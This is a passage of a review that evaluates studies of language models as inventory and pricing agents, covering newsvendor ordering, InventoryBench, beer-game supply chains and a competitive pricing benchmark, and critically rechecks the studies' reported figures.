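The models' explanations fit this description. The most common theme was "balance". After one day of high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units of the expensive product and explained that it was balancing profit against inventory risk. That order loses 368 a day on average. In other rounds, a model calculated the best quantity correctly but then ordered a different amount because of a supposed risk.

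The prompts may have encouraged over-ordering. The paper prints one from round 5 in which the model had ordered 120 units at 9 francs each and demand had been 85. The prompt gives the model's profit as 255 francs, but the model had lost 60, since it took in 1,020 and spent 1,080. The 255 is the margin of 3 francs on each of the 85 units sold, with nothing subtracted for the 35 unsold ones. This may be a slip in an illustration. But if the experiment's code calculated profit the same way, the feedback to the models left out the cost of unsold stock, and ordering too much would be a sensible response. The researchers have published their code, so anyone can check.

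### Other kinds of demand

The researchers repeated the test with demand that follows a bell curve around 150.5. The best orders are then 184 at the low cost and 117 at the high one. At the low cost, GPT-4 ordered 181, 3 units too few. This does not show better reasoning, because it had ordered 182 when demand was uniform and the optimum has since moved closer to that number. At the high cost it ordered 176, which earns about 108 a day on average, compared with 261 for the best order and 213 for ordering the average demand.

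They also used a skewed, lognormal demand distribution, for which the best orders are 165 and 135. GPT-4o ordered 166 and 139, which looks almost optimal without any formula. But the prompt gives the average demand, its range and the direction of the skew, not the spread, so no model could have calculated 165 in the first round. The 139 also conflicts with another table in the paper, which scores runs that began with the cheap product separately from runs that began with the expensive one. An average of 139 matches only the runs that began with the cheap product. The score for the other runs implies an average of about 158, which would make the average across both groups about 148.

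Which product came first also affected orders when demand was uniform. By the same scores, GPT-4o ordered about 178 units of the expensive product when it had started with the cheap one, and about 158 when it started with the expensive one. The researchers attribute this to the way language models process early information. They also point out that GPT-4 moved its order toward the last demand 80% of the time after the switch of product and 77.5% of the time before it. But an agent with the same habit for both products would also show similar rates, so this is weak evidence that the first product had a lasting influence.

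The models did not learn much either. With uniform demand, GPT-4's distance from the best order grew slightly over the rounds, by 0.4 units a round for the low-cost product and 0.8 for the high-cost one. The printed prompts give a model only the previous round's order, demand and profit, plus a running total. If nothing else carried over between rounds, the models had almost nothing to learn from.

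### Do the models chase demand?

*Large Language Newsvendor* reports that models chase demand much more than people do. With uniform demand and the expensive product first, GPT-4o moved its order toward the last demand in 82.5% of rounds after the smallest misses and in every round after the largest. Orders picked at random from the whole range would do so about 53% and 83% of the time. GPT-4o's higher rates suggest that it did react to recent demand, but LLaMA-8B's rates, 37.5% and 69.0%, are lower than random ordering would give, so they are no evidence of chasing. The samples also seem small, since percentages like 85.7% and 92.9%, which are 12 and 13 out of 14, suggest that each one rests on about 14 decisions.

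A clearer difference is that the models changed their orders more often than people did. Schweitzer and Cachon's students repeated their previous order in 64% of decisions. With uniform demand, GPT-4o did so in 0% to 11%. The prompt may be part of the reason, since it asks for a "new ordering decision" from the second round on.

Two other experiments found much steadier behaviour. *AIM-Bench* reports less chasing than in people. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) created 40 simulated shopkeepers for each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave each one the age, gender and background of a real person. Each shopkeeper read full instructions with worked examples of profit, then placed 30 orders. Their orders varied far less than people's, from round to round and from one shopkeeper to another. When the researchers repeated the experiment,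 the new sequences of orders correlated above 0.99 with the old ones. GPT-4o's orders were unstable in one experiment and very steady in another at the same randomness setting, so the instructions seem to matter at least as much as the model.

This steadiness is a problem for researchers who want to use models in place of human subjects. Zhang and colleagues had models play 40 participants in Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment and tested whether their average orders differed significantly from the best ones in the same directions as people's. If a model's orders hardly vary, even a tiny error is statistically significant. A model that always ordered 223 and 77 would pass this test for humanlike ordering, though its errors would cost it less than a tenth of a franc a day.

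### What the formula changes

In its second experiment, *Large Language Newsvendor* added the formula for the best order to the prompt. The researchers report only how fast each model's error changed over the 15 rounds, not the average orders. GPT-4o's error hardly changed, which they take as a sign that it adopted the best order at once. But any fixed order, such as 150 every round, would also keep the error constant. GPT-4's error on the expensive product grew by about 1.2 units a round.

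The third experiment is more useful. The prompt still contained the formula, but the researchers added 900 units to every demand. The table shows the average orders, minus the extra 900, next to those from the first experiment.

| Model | No formula, cost 3 | No formula, cost 9 | Formula, cost 3 | Formula, cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 225 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 212 | 80 |
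| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 226 | 76 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | 102 | 101 |

With the formula, GPT-4o's average orders are almost perfect. GPT-4's remaining errors cost about 3 francs a day on the cheap product and less than 1 on the expensive one, down from 36 and 201. The first and third experiments differ in both the formula and the level of demand, but the formula is much more likely to have caused the improvement.

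The researchers argue instead that the biases must come from the models' architecture and not from a lack of knowledge, because they persist even when the prompt contains the formula. The table is evidence against this for the two GPT models. Their orders changed so much with the prompt that most of the original error cannot be built into them. OpenAI has also not published the architecture of either model, and the researchers observed only their answers. LLaMA-8B is a better example of a fixed limitation. In one case it used the wrong fractile and multiplied average demand by 0.25, which gives about 38 units.

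The researchers treat the third experiment as free of risk because every possible order earns a profit, so they count GPT-4's remarks about "managing risk" as a sign of confusion. But a shop that orders 1,200 units and sells 901 still throws away 299 units that cost 9 francs each. The size of the profit depends on luck, and the best order still has to weigh leftovers against missed sales. GPT-4 can therefore reasonably mention risk, though letting it change the order is a mistake.

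#### Is there a paradox of intelligence?

The paper's main theoretical claim is a "paradox of intelligence". GPT-4, which the researchers call the more sophisticated model, supposedly overthinks and misses the best order quantity, while GPT-4o follows a simple rule and finds it.

The evidence for this is thin. Without the formula, the average orders for the two products together lose at least 237 francs a day for GPT-4, 224 for GPT-4o and 259 for LLaMA-8B. The smallest model did worst, and the two GPT models were nearly equal. With the formula, LLaMA-8B was again by far the worst. The only remaining evidence is that GPT-4 followed the formula less exactly than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was released a year later, so it is not obviously the less capable model.

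Even the best example of overthinking is doubtful. The researchers report that GPT-4 said the formula suggests 225 units, but that it would order 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. They say this happened in the test with the expensive product, for which the formula gives 75. If that is right, GPT-4's main mistake was misapplying the formula, and its cautious adjustment moved it slightly closer to the best order. If the remark instead comes from the test with the cheap product, the adjustment costs only 4.5 francs a day.

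*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models of different sizes and generations, and its results suggest a more limited pattern. On tasks about preferences, answers became more like people's as models became more advanced. On tasks about beliefs, advanced large models often gave rational answers. Chen and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on questions with a right answer, but sometimes more biased on questions that called for judgment. If a newsvendor prompt states the prices, the demand and the goal, the model doesn't have to supply any preferences, so more capable models should do better on it. If the prompt is vague, the model's preferences could affect its order.

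### Anchoring and framing in a second test

*AIM-Bench* tests five models on the newsvendor problem and reports anchoring factors for a high-margin product that costs $3. GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, close to the Cornell students' 0.38 for their high-profit product. GPT-4o scored 1 in one version of the prompt and 0.925 in the other, so it ordered roughly the average demand. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, which means it ordered less than the average demand when the high margin called for ordering more. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small and cheap model, showed no anchoring. This is another reason to doubt that ability at this task rises or falls steadily with a model's size.

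The published chart covers only the high-margin product, so it doesn't show whether Gemini-2.5-flash-lite would have cut its order when the cost rose. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, GPT-4 also did respectably on the cheap product but lost money on the expensive one.

The researchers then rewrote the prompt to encourage slow, deliberate reasoning. The anchoring factor of Qwen-2.5-72B fell from 0.70 to 0.255 in one version of the task and from 0.74 to 0.245 in the other. If demand is uniform, the lost profit grows with the square of this factor, so the new prompt removed almost nine-tenths of the loss. The information about the problem stayed the same, which again suggests that the model could do better than its first answers.

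To test framing, the positive version of the task asked the model to maximise expected profit, and the negative version asked it to minimise how far its profit fell short of what it could have earned by knowing demand in advance. Both versions have the same best order, because the order doesn't affect what the model could have earned with that knowledge. Earlier work had found that GPT models take risks when a problem is about losses and avoid them when it is about gains. The researchers found no such reversal, and the factors for GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B differ little between the two versions.

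### What might reasoning models do?

The closest recent evidence comes from gambles rather than order quantities. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between two gambles. They built the choices from three basic pairs designed to resemble classic experiments without copying them, and varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice.

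The models split into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro chose much as someone maximising expected payoff would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash had correlations below 0.5, and often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options. People's correlation was only 0.14, partly because the researchers had probably picked gambles on which people depart from expected payoff. Neither group of models closely resembled people, and the best match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with people's choices.

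Training seems to explain the split better than size does. Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family, such as a small Qwen model and a version of it trained for mathematics, and found that the reasoning versions were consistently closer to maximising expected payoff. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, but a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters did better than Gemini-2.5-Flash.

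Ge and colleagues also fitted a model of risk-taking to the choices. For gambles with stated odds, the fitted attitude to risk was almost the same for people (0.87) as for the three leading reasoning models (0.81 to 0.87), where 1 means neutral. The reasoning models nearly always picked the option they valued more, while people's choices among losses were close to random. That would fit Su's explanation of newsvendor orders as random errors. But a second version of the model fits people's choices with extreme risk aversion instead, and Ge and colleagues warn against reading the numbers too precisely.

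When models saw only a list of past outcomes instead of the odds, all the leading models moved away from maximising expected payoff. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, while the conversational models and most of the open reasoning models moved a lot. Some of this shift may be rational. A gamble with a 70% chance of $100 might pay out in 15 of 20 trials, and anyone who sees only those trials should estimate the chance at about 75%. Many of the models did better with 100 past outcomes than with 20, which is consistent with sampling error being part of the cause. Real shops usually have past sales and no stated odds, so this harder condition is also more realistic.

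Asking models to explain their choices also changed those choices. Most conversational models came closest to maximising expected payoff when they had to give a one-sentence reason, and did worse when they had to give a mathematical one. *Large Language Newsvendor* asked for a detailed explanation in every round, which may have made its models' orders worse.

These findings suggest that a reasoning model would order closer to 225 and 75 than GPT-4 did, and would be less sensitive to the wording. They don't establish this, because choosing between two gambles is easier than picking one of 300 quantities, and the study has no repeated decisions in which a model could drift or chase demand. The missing experiment would take only 300 decisions per model, with ten runs of 15 rounds for each of the two products. It should leave the formula out of the prompt, because GPT-4o already orders almost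 perfectly with it. It should also state profits correctly after each round and report the average order for each product, so that readers can see whether the model responds to cost.

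## How do AI agents manage stock over many periods?

A newsvendor who orders 75 papers too many loses the money once and starts again the next day. Over-ordering tins that keep costs less, because the shop pays only to store the surplus and can order less tomorrow. A delivery delay makes the task harder. If orders take four periods to arrive, an agent places four more before the first one arrives, so it has to forecast demand for five periods at a time and keep track of everything already on its way.

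Language-model agents manage stock with mixed results. They often detect changes that a simple ordering rule does not account for, such as a lost shipment or a jump in demand. When nothing changes, they usually do worse than the rule, partly because they hold about the same amount of stock whatever it costs.

### InventoryBench

InventoryBench, by Baek and colleagues, contains 1,320 problems in which an agent orders one product for about 50 periods. The agent earns a margin on each unit it sells and pays a storage cost for each unit left at the end of a period. Customers who find the product out of stock leave without buying. The margin is 1, 4 or 19 times the storage cost, which gives critical fractiles of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. Deliveries arrive at once, after four periods, or unreliably. An unreliable delivery takes one, two or three periods or never arrives, each with equal probability.

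The researchers generated demand for 720 of the problems from ten patterns, such as steady demand, a sudden jump or a gradual trend. The other 600 use the 2019 weekly sales of 200 H&M products, and the model also receives the dates and a product description.

The OR rule in the test is a base-stock policy with a cap. It assumes steady demand and deliveries that arrive as promised. It computes the average and standard deviation of all demands so far and uses them to set a target for stock on hand plus orders in transit. For example, with average demand of 100, a standard deviation of 25, a delivery delay of four periods and a fractile of 0.80, the target is 5 × 100 + 0.84 × √5 × 25, or about 547 units. The shop orders enough to reach the target but never more than 141 units at a time.

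The researchers compared this rule with three ways of using a model. The model can place the orders alone, see the rule's recommendation and change it, or supply forecasts from which the rule computes the order. In each period the model gets a fresh prompt with the current stock, past demands, outstanding orders and any notes it wrote earlier.

With Gemini 3 Flash, the rule alone scored 0.445, the model alone 0.494, the rule using the model's forecasts 0.501, and the model adjusting the rule's order 0.538. These scores use the benchmark's optimistic upper bound, so they only rank the methods. With Grok 4.1 Fast, adjusting the rule's order also scored higher than giving the rule forecasts, 0.514 to 0.493. GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 in all three roles, which suggests that it made little use of the rule's advice.

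Gemini's lead over the rule comes entirely from the problems with unreliable deliveries. This table gives its average scores on the 720 generated problems, calculated from the detailed results.

| Who decides | Immediate delivery | Four-period delay | Unreliable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR rule alone | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Model alone | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Model adjusts the rule's order | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
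| Rule uses the model's forecasts | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The rule fails in the last column because it counts a lost order as stock in transit forever. If the target is 400 units and the shop has lost four orders of 100, the rule orders nothing, even when the shelf is empty. In one H&M problem, the rule counted 936 units as in transit and recommended ordering nothing. Gemini worked out that several shipments would never arrive, cut the figure to 390 and ordered 210.

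That is a real skill, but the rule being beaten is a weak one. A rule that wrote off long-overdue orders would avoid most of the damage, so the 0.11 reflects the missing write-off more than the limits of OR. On the 880 problems with dependable deliveries, the rule alone scores higher than the model alone on generated demand (0.677 against 0.630) and about the same on the H&M products (0.486 against 0.488).

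### Steady and changing demand

When demand was steady and deliveries reliable, the rule alone scored 0.802 and Gemini alone 0.653. The rule also did best of the four methods when demand was seasonal, when its variability changed, when its level changed twice, and when each period's demand depended on the last.

Models helped most when demand moved in one direction. Gemini's forecasts raised the rule's score from 0.626 to 0.791 when demand was rising, from 0.521 to 0.657 when it was falling, and from 0.557 to 0.656 after a sudden drop. The rule gives the same weight to every past demand, so it adjusts slowly. The researchers acknowledge that statisticians could add trend and change detection to it, but each kind of change would need its own method. On the H&M products, Gemini's forecasts raised the rule's score from 0.486 to 0.537, helped by knowledge such as when people buy swimwear.

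The same readiness to see change is harmful when average demand is steady. In one such problem, demand averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 25. After demands of 122, 121 and 145, Gemini concluded that the average had risen to 130 or more and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. The next five demands were 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. Gemini was chasing demand and giving written reasons for it, and Baek and colleagues found it still revising its supposed trends several periods later.

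### Stock that hardly responds to cost

A good manager should have stock left over more often when the critical fractile is higher. This table gives the share of periods that ended with stock left over, across all 1,320 problems.

| Who decides | Fractile 0.50 | Fractile 0.80 | Fractile 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR rule alone | 0.470 | 0.527 | 0.597 |
| Rule uses Gemini's forecasts | 0.586 | 0.643 | 0.691 |
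| Gemini adjusts the rule's order | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.741 |
| Gemini alone | 0.736 | 0.752 | 0.764 |

When the margin rose from 1 to 19 times the storage cost, Gemini's share rose by less than 3 percentage points, while the rule's rose by almost 13. This small change is more informative than the levels, which delays distort. GPT-4o behaved similarly in the newsvendor problem, ordering about 175 units whether each cost 3 or 9.

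The missing formula explains only part of this. When Gemini worked alone, its prompt left out the rule and its calculation. When it adjusted the rule's order, the prompt included the formula and a recommended quantity that already reflected the costs, but the share still rose by only 7 points. Gemini seems to have overridden some of the adjustments that the costs called for. A desire for a reserve against late deliveries could justify holding more stock at every fractile, but not nearly the same amount at all of them.

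Some of these problems have a known optimum, although the published scores don't use it. If demand is steady and delivery is immediate, the best policy is to restock each period to the level given by the critical fractile. At a fractile of 0.50, that level is average demand, and each unit of mismatch in either direction costs the profit margin on one unit. With average demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, the average mismatch is about 20 units, so the best expected score is 0.80. The researchers used four kinds of steady demand, and averaging over them gives the optimum in the next table.

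| Critical fractile | Optimum | OR rule | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.619 | 0.716 | 0.751 |
| 0.80 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.883 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| 0.95 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.923 |

The rule's gap from the optimum is no larger than chance would explain, even though it starts with only five past demands. Gemini's gap falls from 20% at a fractile of 0.50 to less than 1% at 0.95, while GPT-5 Mini's rises slightly, from 3% to 5%. Both models barely change their stocking habits across fractiles. Gemini holds plenty of stock, which is cheap when storage costs little, and GPT-5 Mini holds a moderate amount, which suits the lowest fractile best. A test at a single fractile would therefore have ranked the two models according to which fractile was chosen.

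The habit reduces profit far more when there is a delay. With steady demand, a four-period delay and a fractile of 0.50, the rule scored 0.519 and Gemini 0.015. At that fractile, a shop that sells 100 units in a period and has 100 left over makes no profit.

### People and models together

Baek and colleagues also had 69 people play three of the H&M problems in a classroom. People who saw only the rule's recommendation scored 0.466 on average. Those who also saw Gemini's recommendation and its reasons scored 0.534, and those who let the model order but could advise it every four periods scored 0.464. On the same problems without people, the rule scored 0.376 and the model adjusting the rule scored 0.482. People added value partly by spotting lost orders that the model had missed. Nobody played without computer advice, so the experiment doesn't show how an unaided person compares with a model.

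### Rankings that change with the task

In the *AIM-Bench* stock task, where delivery delays are random, GPT-4.1 had the lowest average cost of the five models (332) and GPT-4o the highest (1,090). Stockout rates alone don't show these differences. GPT-4.1 and Qwen-2.5-72B each ran out in about a quarter of periods, but Qwen held almost seven periods' worth of demand on average and GPT-4.1 only 2.4. Since Qwen ran out about as often despite holding more, much of its stock must have been there at the wrong times.

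The same models also played the Beer Distribution Game, and their results suggest that performance on one such task is a poor guide to performance on another. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had the two lowest costs in the game, 14.7 and 15.1, although they had the two highest in the single-shop problem. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the highest cost in the game, 30.4, although it was the only model without an anchoring bias in the newsvendor problem.

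*AIM-Bench* measures the bullwhip effect by dividing the standard deviation of orders at one level of the supply chain by that at the level below. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the highest ratios of the five models, 19.22 and 28.61. When the agents could see information about their partners, Qwen's ratios fell from 13.78 to 4.45 and from 23.07 to 10.73.

GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero with shared information, which is not necessarily an improvement. A firm that passes on exactly the orders it receives has a ratio of 1, while a ratio near zero means that a firm's orders barely vary when its customer's do. The researchers think GPT-4o was copying its partners instead of working out its own orders.

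### 80% below the human average

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested models running all four firms in a 20-week beer game. Customer demand jumped in week 5, as in Sterman's experiment, and the agents didn't know this in advance. The best configuration had an average total cost of 652, which was 80% lower than the average of 3,207 for teams of students at Georgia Tech.

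That average overstates how badly most of the human teams did. The researchers had already excluded one team with a cost of 208,920. Of the remaining 11, four had costs above 4,700, and the median was 1,735. The agents' cost was 62% below the median and 6% below that of the best team, 695.5. GPT-5 mini without any help averaged 2,142, a third below the human average, but seven of the 11 teams did better.

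It is also not entirely clear which model won. The text names Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, but the detailed results list the same performance under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.

Long and colleagues don't compare the agents with an optimum, but another of their experiments gives a lower bound on how far one model was from it. They trained Qwen-3 4B on simulated games with random demand, rewarding orders that led to lower costs. In a 25-week game, the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952. The untrained model, which easily beat the average human team, therefore had costs at least 66% higher than necessary.

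#### Different orders from the same agents

The untrained agents were also unreliable. Across 30 runs of the 25-week game with identical demand, the standard deviation of Qwen's total cost was 26% of its average, and its worst run cost 2,847. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644 in its worst run. A firm that judged the agents by a single run could easily overrate or underrate them.

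In this pattern, which the researchers call "agent bullwhip", the difference between repeated runs grows from retailer to factory and from week to week. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns orders within one game. Agent bullwhip appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand can't have caused it.

A simplified model shows why small inconsistencies grow. Suppose each firm forecasts demand by giving the latest order a weight λ and the previous forecast a weight 1 − λ. It then keeps enough stock on hand and on order to cover θ periods of forecast demand. Each firm up the chain multiplies the variance from a random wobble in orders by at least

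1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

If θ is 3 and λ is 0.2, this factor is 2.6. A fluctuation that starts with the retailer then has at least 17 times the variance when it reaches the factory, three firms up the supply chain.

Asking the model the same question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not solve the problem. Long and colleagues conclude that the ordering policy itself is faulty, since voting only removes chance variation around a model's usual answer. If that answer leaves out goods in transit, voting will not correct the omission.

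Two other measures worked better. A spending limit cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its variation between runs from 26% to 12%. But the limit was set at twice the total customer demand, which no real firm knows in advance. Training on simulated games cut the variation to 13% and the worst run to 1,353. Training worked only when the four firms shared one model and pooled their experience. When each firm trained its own model on its own costs, the results were worse than with no training.

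### A version with a clear best answer

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses Croson and Donohue's version of the beer game, in which each player's best rule is to order the same quantity that was just ordered from them. Players know that demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, so if everyone follows this rule, the variance of orders should be about 6.7 at every level of the supply chain.

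The researchers ran each configuration 32 times, with 20 periods per run. This table gives the median variance of orders, alongside the students' results from an earlier replication of the human experiment.

| Who orders | Own information only | Shared stock information |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on each order | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
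| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Students at UT Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| Students at Wisconsin–Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 |

The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, came closer to the best rule than the others, but the variance of their orders was still about twice what it should have been. The students' average of 8,434 is much worse than their median of 1,148 because a few teams placed enormous orders, while none of the models made errors that large.

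Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple rule that tracks recent demand, and it produced no significant bullwhip effect. They treat this as a drawback because they want agents that imitate people, but in terms of rational ordering, the rule avoided a mistake that the models made.

In a companion paper, *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly each agent's orders reacted to stock on the shelf and to goods already on order. The two reactions should be equally strong, because a case arriving next week reduces the need for new orders as much as a case on the shelf. In all conditions, the agents gave less weight to goods on order than to stock on the shelf, as people do.

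When the researchers put the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, in charge of one upstream firm and left the weaker model in the others, that firm's cost fell but the supply chain's total cost rose. The stronger model may still have done its task well, because each agent's task was to minimise its own firm's cost. Total cost was lowest when all four firms used the stronger model and shared information.

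### When agents do find the optimum

*AI Agent Systems for Supply Chains* (Yoshizato, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of agents placed optimal orders in one restricted scenario of a similar multi-firm problem but missed the optimum in others.

Much of the agents' performance came from the prompt, which set out the order of events in each period and gave them an ordering strategy. The strategy was to cover expected demand during the delivery delay and one further period, plus a safety stock of zσ√(L + 1), where L is the delay, σ measures the variability of demand and z depends on how often the firm is willing to run out. This is essentially the same target that the OR rule uses in InventoryBench. The result is therefore more like GPT-4o's near-perfect newsvendor orders when the formula was in its prompt than like evidence that an agent can discover a policy.

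To handle more scenarios, Yoshizato and colleagues gave the agents a memory of earlier situations and the orders placed in them, which the agents search for the most similar situations before ordering. This method outperformed those they compared it with. But the memory can include solutions that a separate learning program found in simulation, so a good score may reflect the stored answers rather than the model's reasoning.

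### Why the beer-game results disagree

Within any one experiment, the choice of model matters most. In the 20-week game, Long and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini incurred more than twice the costs of the average human team, while its successor, GPT-5 mini, incurred a third less. Comparisons across experiments are much less reliable because no two of these studies use the same prompt, demand and measure of success.

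The prompt can also change the ranking. When Long and colleagues told agents to minimise a weighted average of backlog and storage costs instead of total costs, GPT-4o mini's cost fell by 44%. They call the effect on the stronger models negligible, but in their table the cost of GPT-5 mini rises by 22% and that of the best small Qwen model by 70%. In *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, agents prompted to be risk-averse tended to hold as much stock as possible, which an experimenter could easily mistake for a built-in bias.

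Results on sharing information are also mixed. Jiang and colleagues found that it made orders steadier for every model they tested, and *AIM-Bench* found a large improvement for Qwen. In Long and colleagues' experiments, telling every firm the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, but sharing stock levels along the chain helped little and often made the swings worse. A five-week demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 69%, but the stronger models did better with current demand alone. One plausible reason for the different results on sharing stock levels is that Jiang and colleagues' agents already knew how customers behaved, so they could readily use information about their partners' stock, while Long and colleagues' agents also had to work out whether customer demand had changed.

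Cost settings may matter just as much, but the beer-game studies provide little evidence about their effect. Long and colleagues publish a prompt that uses Sterman's storage and backlog costs, which correspond to a critical fractile of about 0.67. In InventoryBench, Gemini's tendency to hold plenty of stock cost it 20% of the best profit at one fractile and almost nothing at another. An agent with a similar tendency could look rational or wasteful in the beer game depending only on the two costs in its prompt. Rerunning the game with storage as expensive as backlog, then with storage nearly free, would show whether the agents' orders respond to cost at all.

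## Do language models set prices near the optimum?

A shop that knows its demand curve can calculate its best price. The shop described earlier, which pays 20 for each unit and sells 100 − p units at price p, earns the most, 1,600, by charging 60. Any other price reduces profit by the square of its distance from 60, so charging 50 or 70 loses 100. An agent that has this curve in its prompt and still charges 70 has made a mistake. Most shops have to find the curve by charging different prices and watching what sells, and even a perfect reasoner loses some profit that way. Three recent studies of language models as price-setters all leave the curve out of the prompt, so their results mix losses from mistakes with unavoidable losses from learning the curve.

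### What it costs to learn a demand curve

Suppose the shop knows its demand curve is a straight line but doesn't know which line, and that sales at any price vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 units. It charges 50 for five days and 70 for five days, draws a line through the two average sales figures, and charges the best price for that line from then on. Each of the ten test days costs 100 in lost profit. After that, the shop's price is typically a little under 4 away from the true optimum, which costs about 13 a day. Over 100 days its regret is about 2,200, or 1.4% of the best possible profit.

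Testing each price for 20 days would bring the final price closer to 60 but raise the total regret to about 4,200. Testing each for only two days would also raise the regret, because the shop would charge a worse price for 96 days. A better learning method would use the sales from later days too and lose somewhat less than 2,200.

A shop that tries only prices of 59 and 61 learns very little, because expected sales at the two prices differ by 2 units. It needs about 50 days at each price before the difference reaches twice its standard error. At prices of 50 and 70, one day each is enough. An agent that keeps its prices close to its first guess may therefore look prudent but never find out that the guess was wrong.

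The optimal way to learn is hard to compute, so a tester can compare the agent with a good learning algorithm that has the same information. Any loss beyond the algorithm's is more likely to be the agent's error.

### Demand that drifts

In the pricing task in *EconEvals*, an agent sets prices for 100 periods without seeing the demand curve, which changes over time. It uses tools to look up past results and to act. Fish and colleagues generate the markets artificially and can make them harder as models improve. As in the buying task, they know the information hidden from the agent, so they can compute the most profitable prices in every period. The agent's score compares its profit over the last 50 periods with the profit from those prices.

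Leaving the first 50 periods out of the score lets the agent experiment without penalty. It still has to give up some profit to experiment later, because if it stops, it can't tell how far demand has moved. Suppose demand in the shop above rises by half a unit each period at every price, so the best price rises by 0.25. An agent that finds the right price in period 50 and never changes it will be charging 12.5 too little by period 100, but it will still earn 97.5% of the best possible profit over periods 51 to 100. If demand rose by two units a period, the same agent would earn only 81%. A pricing score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how fast demand moves, and an agent that has stopped learning can still score in the high nineties.

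In February 2026, Fish and colleagues revised the paper to cover eight models, up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest. They did not run a learning algorithm on the pricing task, so the scores can rank the models but can't show how much of any model's shortfall a good learning algorithm would have avoided.

### Rivals that respond

Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, do include learning algorithms, and they add competitors. In their benchmark, Bazaar, a language model is one of four merchants who bid for the same 24 customers over about 80 rounds. Each bid is a product and a price. The product has three features, each at one of five levels, and each customer takes the offer whose value to them most exceeds its price. The agent knows its own costs but not what the customers value. After each auction it sees the winner,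 the winning product and the price.

The other three merchants are simple programs. Each can supply one feature cheaply and always offers only that feature, at the top level. Each starts with a margin of $3 over cost, raises it by $0.50 to $1.50 whenever it wins a customer, and lowers it by $0.25 to $0.75 whenever it loses. The margin never falls below $1.

For each auction, Ahmed and colleagues compute the hindsight profit, which is the most the agent could have earned if it had known the customer's values and the rivals' bids. Regret efficiency is the agent's actual profit divided by its total hindsight profit. They also split the shortfall, or regret, into profit missed by losing auctions the agent could have won at a profit and profit missed by winning at too low a price. This table gives averages over ten runs, and its hindsight profit is the sum of the agent's profit and regret.

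| Model | Profit | Hindsight profit | Regret efficiency | Lost by pricing too low | Lost by losing auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, extended thinking | $2,976 | $9,281 | 0.321 | $3,628 | $2,678 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 | $8,443 | 0.310 | $4,264 | $1,565 |
| Opus 4.6, default settings | $2,769 | $9,399 | 0.295 | $3,769 | $2,861 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | $8,564 | 0.225 | $5,058 | $1,570 |
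| Opus 4.7, default settings | $1,001 | $10,143 | 0.100 | $3,945 | $5,197 |
| GPT-5.4, default settings | $266 | $11,023 | 0.025 | $3,054 | $7,703 |

Every model earned less than a third of its hindsight profit. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78% of its auctions and Opus 4.6 won 68%, but Opus earned more on each sale. Across the models, profit followed the margin per sale more closely than the share of auctions won.

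More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's profit sevenfold. It lost far fewer auctions, and the money it lost by pricing too low rose by about $2,000. Ahmed and colleagues describe this as a shift from losing auctions to underpricing. But the model also won twice as many auctions, so it had twice as many chances to price too low. The loss from underpricing per auction won fell from about $4.50 to about $3.50, so its pricing probably improved as well.

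#### Why the comparison point moves

The hindsight profits in the table differ by up to $2,600, although every model faced the same customers and the same kind of rivals. The rivals' prices depend on the agent's earlier actions, so those actions affect the maximum profit the agent is measured against.

Based on the published costs and values, and ignoring small random variations, a customer who cares mainly about feature A values the A specialist's product at $6.20 more than its features cost to make. The same customer values the agent's best product at $6.00 more than its features cost. The agent can therefore win this customer only if its profit margin is at least $0.20 below the specialist's.

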